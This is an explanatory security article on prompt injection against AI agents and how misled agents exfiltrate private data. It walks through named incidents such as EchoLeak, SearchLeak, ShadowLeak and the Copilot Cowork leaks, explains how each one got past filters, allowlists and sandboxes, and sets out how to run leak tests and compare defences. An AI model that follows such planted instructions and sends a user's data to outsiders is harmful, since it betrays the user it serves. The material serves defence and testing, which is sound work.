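# Web access and data leaks in AI agents: limiting what a successful prompt injection can send out

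## How a misled agent comes to leak data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a page reader, a mail client or a code runner. People give agents private material to work on, and the same agents read web pages, mail and documents that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, a stranger puts an instruction in one of those texts, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this as a kind of social engineering, in which a third party misleads the model through the content of the conversation. If the agent can also contact outside systems, it may send private data to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration.

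In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, listed cases of such leaks from April 2023 onwards in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack, Mistral, xAI and Anthropic. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Hostile pages also exist outside researchers' demonstrations. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live sites with hidden text that aimed to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

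Suppose a woman uses an assistant for her correspondence and appointments. It holds a mail key, a credential that lets software read her mailbox and send from it. It also keeps memories of earlier conversations, including her name, city and employer, and it can open a file of medical notes. She asks it to summarise a web page. The task requires none of this information or access, but the assistant has all of it within reach while it reads the page. The memories and the medical file are "notes" in a broad sense, meaning private material that is not a credential. They need separate thought because she can't cancel and replace them after a leak, as she could a mail key.

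### What reaches the model

Developers long disagreed about what "agent" means. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model uses a tool by producing a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs, such as the address of a page. Ordinary software, not the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues from the longer conversation, either requesting another tool or writing its answer.

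For many tools, the developer's own application runs that software and sends each result back to the model in a user message, inside a block marked as a tool result. Anthropic runs other tools on its own servers, including web search and web fetch, which retrieves the page at a given address and returns its text to the model. The loop can repeat several times there before the developer's application receives anything, so a page load may be over before anyone outside Anthropic could look at it.

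A model's context is everything it works from at a given moment: the operator's instructions, the conversation, any memories and the tool results so far. When the medical-notes assistant opens the web page, its context holds the woman's request, the text of the page and, if the assistant loads them at the start, her saved memories. The medical file stays outside the context until a tool reads it, but the model can request that tool at any turn of the loop. The agent can read the mail key if the developer left it somewhere the agent has access to, but not if the developer kept it in separate software.

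What the tool delivers can also differ from what a person sees on the page. Page-reading tools may pass on titles, descriptions written for search engines, and text that the page never displays. Some assistants also fetch a preview of any link that comes up in conversation. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hostile instruction can then enter the context even though the user neither asked for the page nor saw the instruction.

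### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from text

Older software faces a similar problem in SQL injection, where someone types a database command into a web form and a careless program runs it. A good remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the form entry separately, so the database engine never treats the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that nothing in a language model could enforce this separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and it receives both the woman's request and the stranger's page simply as earlier tokens.

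Developers use special markers to show where the user's turn and each tool result begin, and they train models to give the user's words more authority than a tool's output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests why role labels work so poorly. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only from the traces that the labels left. When the researchers applied it to a short conversation about gardening, the style of the text affected the result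 more than the labels did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent under the correct labels, 83 per cent with no labels, and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words. In that last case, the passages registered as user text with a probability of only 2 per cent.

For an agent, this confusion is dangerous when web text sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues measured the confusion across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, and the share that succeeded rose from 2 per cent where it was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. This is decent evidence that the confusion is connected to the leaks. However, the gardening study used a single small open model, and the method requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial systems.

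Commercial assistants also take on tasks they find in documents. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, asked two assistants, Claude and Codex, for complete worked answers to an algebra quiz. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that did not appear on the printed page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. This suggests that a document can add to an agent's task even when the agent has noticed something odd. It is only weak evidence about whether either assistant would have sent out a secret, because the extra request was harmless and looked much like the rest of the task.

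Models have become much harder to mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports the company's best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection. An earlier model, Opus 5, withstood all 129 browser scenarios, though The Decoder also reports that attackers had a 2.0 per cent success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test. Attackers have also adapted. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a shift from blunt commands to messages that resemble the ordinary business correspondence a con artist might write. Filtering out these messages is roughly the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the background needed to judge it. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Someone who sets up an agent should therefore expect the model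 to follow a hostile page now and then, and should consider what could happen when it does.

### From an ordinary request to a stranger's server

In the medical-notes example, a leak takes five steps.

1. The user makes an ordinary request. She asks for a summary of a web page.
2. The agent reads a hostile page. Web fetch returns the article together with an instruction that someone has hidden in it, and both enter the context.
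3. The model follows the page. It treats the gathering of some private detail as part of the task, and requests the medical file if the detail is not already in the context.
4. A tool sends a request. The model calls web fetch again, this time with an address on the attacker's site, and the address itself contains the detail.
5. The outsider's server records the request, and the attacker reads the detail in the server's log.

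The assistant can then write a perfectly good summary.

The fourth step works because a web fetch sends data as well as receiving it, even though it uploads no file, submits no form and changes nothing on the other site. To request a page, the agent has to send the site an address. The part of the address that usually holds a search term or a page number can also hold a line from a medical file. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. The attacker therefore needs no special equipment to collect the data, and the site does not even have to return a page.

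A "read-only" tool is limited in what it can change, but it can still disclose data. Security engineers use the word egress for any traffic from the agent or its tools to a system outside the operator's control. Fetching a page is egress, and so is loading an image, since an image also has a web address. Willison includes links that the assistant only shows to the user, because clicking a link sends its address.

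The woman would probably notice none of this. OpenAI says such a request may happen in the background, while an image loads or a link preview appears, without the model writing anything sensitive in the chat. Lan and colleagues built the whole chain on a closed test system with a small open model and found that 95 per cent of successful leaks escaped checks on the assistant's final answer. Their set-up favoured the attacker, since the secret was plainly visible in the context and nothing cleaned the page text. But checks on the final answer would have the same blind spot with a stronger model, because the evidence is in the record of tool calls and network requests.

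### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

Willison identified three conditions for this kind of theft and called the combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Anyone who can get text in front of an agent with all three can turn it against its user. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Without private data, the agent has nothing of value to leak; without untrusted content, an outsider has no way to give it instructions; and without external communication, it can't send the data out.

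One tool can supply more than one item on the list, which makes the list harder to check than it looks. Web fetch brings in strangers' text and also sends out web addresses, so adding it to an assistant that already holds private notes completes the trifecta. Anthropic's documentation for the tool advises developers against enabling it where the model handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. A mailbox also supplies two items, because it holds private data and any stranger can add text to it. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot send out files. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that supplied all three items, since it could read public comments, open private projects and publish text.

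Willison's trifecta covers only data theft. The pages that Zscaler found were designed to obtain payments, which an agent can make without access to private files. OpenAI uses two broader terms, "source" for a way an attacker can influence the system and "sink" for a capability that becomes dangerous when misused, such as sending a message or making a payment. Willison's list is more useful to someone worried about leaks because it treats private data as a separate item that one can remove.

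Both schemes rest on an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that someone with less authority tricks into misusing it. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, collected usage statistics, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

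Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler acting for two parties, with authority from each and no way to keep the two authorities apart. He noted that the code was correct when written and became wrong only when someone added the extra permission. Similarly, when an operator connects web fetch to the medical-notes assistant, the tool that opens the medical file becomes unsafe even though it has not changed.

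Hardy could fix his deputy with capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. To make the deputy write to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a token for that file, and he had none. A language model is harder to fix. In the case that Lan and colleagues describe, it is clear whom the agent serves but not what that person wanted, because the agent cannot reliably tell the user's wish to have a page read from the instructions in the page. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends fixed limits on what the surrounding system can do, enforced by ordinary software outside the model. This seems right even if models keep improving, because such limits still hold when the model fails.

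### Three separate questions

Reports of prompt injection often don't separate whether the model was misled, whether it could reach private data, and whether that data could get out. Each question needs different evidence.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of a hostile instruction in the context from a successful injection, in which the model follows that instruction instead of the user's task. Whether the model does so varies from run to run, so success has to be measured as a rate. The injection in Howard's quiz succeeded in this sense but leaked nothing, because the hidden problem required neither private data nor a message to an outsider.

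Whether an agent can reach private data depends mostly on how its operator set it up, and the operator can check this without staging an attack. Private data includes more than passwords and keys. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described how the researcher Ayush Paul got Claude's page-reading tool to leak a user's name, home city and employer. Claude had access to memories of past conversations, and the leak required no password. Anthropic has since closed that route.

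Whether data can get out also depends on how the agent is set up, and this is where people most easily deceive themselves. Suppose the woman's assistant ignores the hostile page and returns a clean summary. That page did not mislead it that day, but the assistant can still read private data and send it out. If she then takes away the mail key, a stranger can no longer use the assistant to send mail in her name, but it can still read the memories and the medical file and send them out through web fetch.

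## Listing what the agent can read and how data can leave

Taking away the mail key deals with only one item, and the woman with the medical-notes assistant has no list of the others. A useful inventory has one list of everything the agent can read and another of every way that data can get from the agent to an outsider. An operator can write most of both lists from permissions, settings and documentation. Microsoft advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed, so the inventory covers what a misled agent could do with its access.

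### What the agent can read

The first list covers what the agent can read, starting with whatever is in its context before it calls any tool, including saved memories. An attacker can use a hostile page to request this material without any further access. The list then covers what tools can retrieve, such as files, connected accounts like mail and calendars, and any keys stored where the agent can open them. Each entry should describe what the permissions allow, because a misled agent does not limit itself to what the task needs.

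People can usually open more files than they remember. Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that sends mail, edits documents and carries out longer tasks for office workers. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, it inherits the user's permissions and can open only the files and mail that the user can open. *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, describes how access tends to build up in ordinary accounts through old Teams memberships, sites open to the whole organisation, and folders open to anyone with the link. An employee may never have noticed that she can open the salary spreadsheet, but an agent searching on her behalf can find it.

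Each entry should also name every tool that can reach the data. By default, Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its file reader from opening files that the developer had excluded from the shared code, but the block didn't cover its command runner. In a demonstration that Willison recounts in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, the model used a general system command to read a blocked file of cloud keys.

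Adding a column for who else can write to each source helps show where hostile instructions could come in. Web pages and incoming mail are the obvious sources. PromptArmor's guide adds calendar invitations, chats with guests, replies from plugins, and the comments and speaker notes in shared documents. The guide also lists "skills", files of saved instructions that users often download from strangers. Cowork automatically finds skills in a folder of the user's cloud storage, and Microsoft does not check the ones that users add.

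### Who makes the request

For each way data can leave, the second list needs to state who makes the request, whether the user sees it, and which setting blocks it. Who makes the request largely determines the other two. A request from the user's browser, unlike one from the provider's server, leaves from her own computer, where her employer's monitoring may record it.

Web fetch often runs on the provider's server, which can make leaks hard to detect. In ShadowLeak, an attack demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, researchers connected the tool to a Gmail account and sent that account an email with hidden instructions. In every one of their repeated tests, the agent found private data in the inbox and visited a web address that contained it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this request could be missing from both the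 user's browser and the company's monitoring. The user sees, at most, an entry in the agent's record of tool calls. Turning off web fetch prevents this kind of leak. Some products also offer an allowlist, which limits web fetch to named destinations.

Code can make requests from the user's machine or from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the code can reach. The user normally sees the code's result but not its traffic. The inventory must cover the sandbox's network access setting and any outside service that will act on a request from the sandbox. Cowork had a file-sync service that would contact any address supplied by code in the sandbox. PromptArmor reported the flaw in June 2026 and Microsoft confirmed a fix in August, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. In ChatGPT's code environment, even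 looking up a site's name could carry data out.

An agent that can send email or post to chat can leak data through those services. The user may find a copy in her sent folder afterwards, but she sees the message beforehand only if the product asks for her approval. Removing the agent's permission to send prevents leaks by this route. Calendar invitations can also leak data, because their text goes to everyone invited.

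An agent can also leak data through shared documents, without contacting the outsider. It puts private text somewhere the outsider can already open, and the outsider collects it later. The user notices only if she checks the document's sharing settings. PromptArmor's guide warns that when Cowork reorganises files, it can move sensitive ones into folders with looser permissions. Read-only access prevents such leaks through files, and blocking plugins that write to outside services prevents them through those services.

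Microsoft (2025) also lists covert channels, in which an outsider learns something from a visible effect of a tool, even if the tool sends no private text. Whether the agent calls the tool can reveal a single bit, which is far too little to copy a medical file but enough to answer a yes-or-no question about a diagnosis. Most operators could not remove every such signal, but they can at least record which tools have effects that outsiders can observe.

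### Images in the chat window

As soon as the user's browser displays an answer containing an image, it requests the image from whatever address the model wrote. The user may see only a broken image. An ordinary link leaks data only when the user clicks it. The company that runs the chat page can remove outside links and images, or it can give the browser a content security policy that allows images only from listed domains.

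EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past all of these protections. The security company Aim Security discovered it, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). An outsider sent an employee an email worded as instructions to her. When she later asked Copilot about something at work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal material and write an answer that included private data in an image address.

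Microsoft's first safeguard, a classifier that looks for injections, missed the email because the email never mentioned an AI. The filter for outside links missed a less common way of writing them. The content security policy blocked the attacker's domain but allowed several of Microsoft's own, including one with a Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted that service, which then contacted the attacker from Microsoft's server.

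Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history, any mail and files it had retrieved, and the names of the user and her organisation. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented this. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, the month before the public disclosure. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had not affected its customers.

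In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that it responds to such reports by blocking the general class of leak, including variants. But a year after EchoLeak, researchers at the security company Varonis found another relay through a Microsoft service. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that began when the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link opened Copilot's enterprise search with text filled in, and Copilot treated that text as an instruction. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address.

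Microsoft had a filter that would have turned the image into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete, and the browser had already requested the image while the answer was arriving. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address from Bing's own servers. Blocking any one of these three steps would have stopped the leak.

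The demonstration took only an email's subject line, but Copilot could also search the victim's calendar and her organisation's files. Services often put login codes in subject lines, so an agent with no passwords of its own can still leak a temporary credential if it can read the mailbox. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, rates the flaw critical, records no exploitation, and states that Microsoft has fully mitigated it and customers don't need to act.

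Both attacks used an approved service that fetches addresses for other people. Taler recommends checking allowlists for any domain that does this. The inventory should therefore record each approved service's name and what the service does with an address it receives. It should also record who owns the domain. Salesforce's agent product still allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired, and Willison describes a test in which researchers registered that domain and received sales contacts' data.

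An operator who runs the chat page can collect some of this information automatically. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* recommends running a strict image policy in report-only mode, where the browser reports images that break the policy but still loads them. This produces a list of destinations from ordinary use, but the list has a serious gap because the browser can't report requests made by other servers. In the SearchLeak case, it could have reported its own request to Bing, but not Bing's request to the attacker.

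### Link previews and messages to oneself

People also talk to agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. When a message contains a link, these apps can request the page to show a preview with its title and a thumbnail. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains how these previews let a link leak data without the user clicking it. The messaging service requests the page as soon as the agent's message arrives, so the data has already gone by the time the user sees the message.

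PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through messaging apps, could leak any private data available to the model through link previews in its default Telegram configuration. The company's example log contained a name and a service key. Turning off the link-preview option in OpenClaw's Telegram settings stopped the preview request in PromptArmor's test, and the user loses only the thumbnail and description. The setting applies only to Telegram, so an operator who connects the same agent to Slack needs to check link previews there too.

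Mail has a similar problem when messages can load images from outside. Microsoft presents user approval as Cowork's main protection. According to its *Application card*, the agent pauses before sending mail, posting messages or modifying files so that the user can review the action. PromptArmor reports an exception in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Cowork sent mail and Teams messages to the user herself without asking, and she had no setting to change this.

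Cowork could send messages to its own user without approval, presumably because they seemed harmless. These messages could contain images from outside sites, which Outlook or Teams requested when the user opened the message. Cowork could also obtain download links that worked for anyone who had them. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a skill file with hidden instructions and asked for a review of her week. Cowork sent her a Teams message with download links inside the image addresses. When she opened it, the attacker received the links and could download the files, which contained financial and personal data. Cowork's own activity log did not include the message's content.

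The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Five trials with one injection are not enough to estimate reliably how often an attack would succeed elsewhere, but they do establish that the agent had a way to send data out. With a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, the agent searched more thoroughly and exposed more documents. Someone who schedules the weekly review to run automatically would not be there to stop the attack.

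PromptArmor treated the leak as a risk in the product's design and reported no fix from Microsoft for this route. It recommends reducing what users can access and blocking downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which prevents Cowork from obtaining the download links. Blocking downloads also limits what users can do with the files. They can view them only in a browser and cannot print them, sync them or open them in Word or Excel. Even with downloads blocked, the agent can still leak any text it has read by including it in the message itself.

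### The inventory for the medical-notes assistant

Suppose the woman uses her assistant in a browser and, when she is out, through Telegram. Her medical file is in a cloud folder, and she has given the assistant permission to read, edit and share files. The mail key also covers her calendar. The assistant has no tool for running code. Her first list would look like this.

| What it can read | How it enters the context | Who else can write there | If it leaks |
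|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Already there | Anyone whose text a tool brings in | She cannot take it back |
| Memories: name, city, employer | Loaded at the start | Nobody directly, though a misled assistant might save something false | She cannot take them back |
| Medical file | Through the file tool | Anyone with editing rights to the folder | She cannot take it back |
| Mailbox | Through the mail tool | Anyone who knows her address | She cannot take it back, but login codes expire |
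| Calendar | Through the mail tool | Anyone who can send her an invitation | She cannot take it back |
| Mail key | Only if it is stored where a tool can read it | Nobody, if separate software holds it | She can cancel and replace it |

The second list is longer than she might expect for an assistant that handles letters and appointments.

| Way out | Who makes the request | What she sees | What closes it |
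|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | The provider's server | At most, an entry in the tool record | Turning it off; an allowlist narrows it |
| Images in an answer | Her browser | A picture, a broken picture or nothing | A block on outside images, if the provider offers one |
| Links in an answer | Her browser, when she clicks | The link, but perhaps not the full address | Removal of outside links by the provider |
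| Link previews | Telegram | The message and perhaps a preview | Turning off previews for the assistant's messages |
| Mail and invitations to others | The mail service | A sent copy, or an approval request beforehand | Read-only access to mail and calendar |
| Mail to herself | Her mail app, when she opens it | An ordinary message | Read-only mail access, or blocking outside images in the app |
| Shared files | The outsider, who opens the file | Nothing, unless she checks who has access | Read-only access to the folder |
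| Code | Nobody, because the tool is absent | Nothing | Leaving the tool off |

She can make several changes without affecting the summary. With read-only access to the folder, the assistant can still open her medical notes, and it can summarize a web page without permission to send invitations. Turning off web fetch is a harder choice, because she would then have to supply the page's text herself.

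She cannot fill in some cells from the settings. The provider may not document whether its chat window loads outside images, or which of its approved services will fetch an address for someone else. She should write "unknown" in those cells and assume data can leave that way until a test with harmless data shows whether it can.

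## Testing whether an agent leaks

The woman with the medical-notes assistant can settle many of the "unknown" cells in her inventory without a hostile page. She gives the assistant a made-up sentence and asks it to open a web address that contains the sentence and points to a server she controls. If the sentence appears in the server's log, data can leave by that route. If the model refuses, that is much weaker evidence, because it may comply next time. She can count the route as closed only if software outside the model blocked the request.

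Testing whether a hostile page could make the assistant send such a request is a separate task that takes more than one trial, because results vary from run to run. Two experiments from 2026 are good guides to designing these trials. They also compare safeguards, but on old or small models.

### Designing the trials

The tester needs a worthless secret. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave their agents a made-up token that unlocked nothing. Security researchers call such a marker a canary, and it should be distinctive enough never to appear in an outgoing request by chance. A tester who worries about notes leaking should also plant fake ones, such as an invented diagnosis in a dummy medical file and an invented employer in the memories. If each source has its own invented detail, the tester can tell which source leaked. The test should run in a separate account with no real data,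 because a successful test attack on the woman's own account could leak her real information.

Rahman and Kim replaced the agent's tools with stand-ins that recorded each request and never opened a connection. Lan and colleagues let the requests run, but on a closed local system where a simulated attacker's server logged whatever arrived. Stand-ins are safer and record exactly what the model tried to do, but they miss traffic that other software generates, such as link previews and images that a browser loads. Testing a finished product therefore requires the real network path, ending at a server the tester controls.

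Each hostile page also needs a clean copy without the injected instruction. Rahman and Kim counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret on the clean page and leaked it on the hostile one. Without this comparison, a tester might blame the page for something the agent does anyway, such as including the user's city in a web search.

Whether a trial counts as a leak depends on the agent's outbound traffic, not its final answer. It helps to record separately whether the model tried to send the secret, whether something blocked the attempt, and whether data arrived. Zero leaks could mean that the model never tried or that a filter blocked every attempt, and a reworded injection could get the model to try without weakening the filter. The tester should search the traffic for fragments and altered forms of the secret as well as exact copies. The tester should also check that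 the agent still did its job, because an agent that refuses every task will also show zero leaks.

### A small model that leaked in most runs

*Silent Egress* (Lan and colleagues, February 2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5 7B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the system automatically loaded the page's title, description and text into the context, which already contained a fake secret in plain view.

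The researchers put the hostile instruction in the page's title, its description for search engines, its main text or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, in which one address forwards the visitor to another. Following the instruction meant sending the secret either in one request or in pieces spread over several. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all. They also ran 120 controls with clean pages, and the agent did not contact the attacker's server in any of them.

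With hostile pages, the attacker's server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs (88 per cent, though the paper's abstract gives about 89). When one request was enough, the rate was 97 or 100 per cent wherever the instruction was placed. Redirects made little difference.

Sending the secret in pieces was harder for the model. Something reached the server in about 77 per cent of those runs, compared with 99 per cent of the single-request runs. But the pieces were also harder to recognise. The first request contained recognisably sensitive text in 97 per cent of the single-request runs and only 26 per cent of the others, so a filter that inspects requests one at a time could miss much of this traffic. (The paper gives an even lower figure, 16 per cent, for the first three requests taken together. By the paper's own definition this is impossible, since the first three include the first.)

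A tester who read only the answers would have noticed about 21 of the 423 leaks, because 95 per cent of them left no sign in the answer.

The 88 per cent figure is not an estimate for current commercial assistants, because the set-up favoured the attacker and the model was small. Lan and colleagues did not test stronger models, but argue that these might do worse because they use tools more reliably and follow instructions more closely.

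The researchers then compared defences. They chose one combination, with the instruction in the main text and the secret in a single request, and ran it 30 times under each condition.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the operator's instructions | 67% | 67% |
| Labels marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
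| Warning and labels together | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of destinations | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words associated with keys and passwords | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of these together | 0% | 0% |

With the allowlist, the model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and ordinary software blocked it every time. The warning helped somewhat, but the model still leaked the secret in two-thirds of the runs. The labels alone had no measurable effect.

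The other zeros are less reliable. The block on suspicious addresses looked for particular words, one of which appears in the paper's example of an attacker's address. The filter for random-looking text had nothing to block, because the model did not try to leak anything in those 30 runs. A filter on outgoing requests should not change what a model tries to send. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such text while the filter is active, but it is unclear how the model would know the filter was active.

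Even the allowlist faced an easy test, because the attacker's domain was not on it. Lan and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a compromised site on the list or an approved site that redirects visitors elsewhere. The SearchLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot used an approved service in a similar way.

### The same leak in different words

A tester who tries only blunt commands may conclude that a model is safe when it is not. Rahman and Kim showed this in August 2026 with six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and four open models with seven to nine billion parameters each. All six are old or small by current standards.

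In a single step, each agent read a page and then either finished the task or sent data to an address. Its instructions allowed it to send the fake token only to one trusted host. A run counted as a leak if the token went to any other host or appeared in the reply.

The experiment began with ten kinds of fairly overt attack, including direct commands, hidden text and appeals to urgency. GPT-4o leaked in none of 200 trials, GPT-4o mini in 10 per cent of its trials, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the open models, in 19.5 per cent. These first results alone would have supported the view that more capable models are safe from this kind of attack.

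The researchers then reworded the attacks without changing their intended effect. Some pages presented the token as a routine technical detail that the request had to include. Others gave the attacker's server a name resembling that of the trusted host. GPT-4o leaked in 40 per cent of trials overall, and in every trial for two of the wordings. Four of the other five models also leaked much more often than under the overt attacks. Gemma 2 9B had the largest increase, from 22 to 86 per cent. The fifth, Mistral 7B, rose only from 26 to 27.5 per cent.

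These percentages depend heavily on the exact pages, so a single fixed page is a poor test, whether the attack succeeds or fails. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one of their most effective pages, and the success rates against GPT-4o ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with a mean of 52. An attacker who tried three of the five would have had a 96 per cent chance that at least one worked. Thirteen pages that tried new approaches all failed, across 130 trials, although some of the same ideas worked when the researchers added them to a page that was already effective.

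A page that otherwise made GPT-4o leak the secret every time caused no leaks in 20 trials when it described the secret as a credential. Removing the operator's confidentiality instruction had little effect. Under the reworded attacks, GPT-4o leaked in 32 per cent of trials with the instruction and 38 per cent without it, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same test. The model seems to have reacted more to the hostile page's wording than to the operator's instruction.

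This protection did not extend to every model. GPT-4o mini leaked in 85 per cent of trials when a page presented the token as necessary to authenticate the request. The protection may also do little for notes, because a home city or a diagnosis doesn't look like a credential and an attacker has no reason to call it one. This is an inference, since the experiment did not include notes, but it is a good reason to test with fake notes instead of assuming that a result for a fake key will carry over.

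Rahman and Kim also tried four pages on the ChatGPT product, using their own account, and found no leaks in 48 valid trials. Some of the same pages had succeeded every time against GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. The researchers could not tell whether a different model, a filter on web pages, stricter instructions or something else in the product stopped them. They scored only whether the token appeared in ChatGPT's reply, and they connected no other accounts, so the result doesn't cover silent requests, which made up most of the leaks in the earlier experiment.

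### Which defences survived the rewording

*The Framing Gap* also compares defences, using stronger attacks than the earlier comparison did. Its tests used several set-ups, so each row of the table is best read against its own baseline.

| Defence | Model | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to send the token "in any form" | GPT-4o | 32% | 0% |
| The same instruction without the words "in any form" | GPT-4o | 32% | 49% |
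| Filter that looks for the exact token | GPT-4o | 57% | 50% |
| Filter that also reverses familiar disguises | GPT-4o | 57% | 0% |
| The same filter, against disguises it was not written for | GPT-4o | 33% | 33% |
| Separate input channel for untrusted text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 39% |
| SecAlign, a training method against injection | Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 33% |
| Allowlist of destinations | Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% |
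| One part reads the page, another part acts | Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% |

There were no leaks in 120 trials with the broad instruction, but this result depended on a single catch-all phrase. When the researchers removed the phrase and kept the list of forbidden behaviours, the leaks returned. An operator might as well include such a phrase, since it is easy to add, but shouldn't rely on it.

In these trials, the hostile pages contained instructions for the model to disguise the token before sending it. A filter that searched for the exact token missed most of the disguised copies. An improved filter caught every disguise its designers had anticipated but always missed one they hadn't. Private notes would be even harder to catch, because the model can paraphrase a diagnosis in ordinary words, leaving no fixed string to search for.

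SecAlign does work against the attacks it was designed for. Rahman and Kim tested it with a standard injection, which the untreated model followed in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none. But the training did not carry over to an agent with tools and a request that looked like part of its task. The figures of 21, 33 and 39 per cent do not support a reliable ranking, because repeated runs of one test could differ by about 13 percentage points.

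The allowlist had zero outgoing leaks by definition, because the researchers counted a leak only when the secret token went to an untrusted host, and the allowlist blocks all requests to untrusted hosts, including legitimate ones. Separating the part of the agent that reads pages from the part that acts also resulted in zero leaks, because the part that read the hostile page never held the token. In a small check, nine of ten summaries produced this way were still useful, but summarising suits this design because the agent can plan the task before reading the page.

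A separate model that only checked pages for hostile instructions caught all 80 reworded pages and flagged no clean ones. Its prompt described this kind of attack, so the result is a best case. Still, it suggests that a model can recognise an instruction as hostile when that is its only task, even if a similar model would follow it while writing a summary.

Both experiments suggest that restricting where data can go works better than trying to make the model more suspicious. However, Rahman and Kim tested only single steps. An agent that can retry after a refusal, or split a secret across several requests, might find gaps that their trials could not reveal.

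### Results for current models

Current models resist injections far better than the ones in these experiments. The published figures mostly measure whether the model carried out a hostile instruction in a simulated environment, and data theft was one of several attack goals. They are therefore closer to measuring how often a model is misled than how often private data leaks.

The most useful comparison comes from the security company Gray Swan, which runs public competitions to mislead agents and turns the best attacks into a benchmark. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such competition. The group includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and from the British and American government institutes for AI security, so the benchmark is independent of any single developer but not of the industry.

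Anthropic reports results on 1,804 of these attacks, in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and controlling a computer screen. Given 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0 per cent chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's September 2026 model, and a 4.8 per cent chance against the older Opus 5. Among the other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent.

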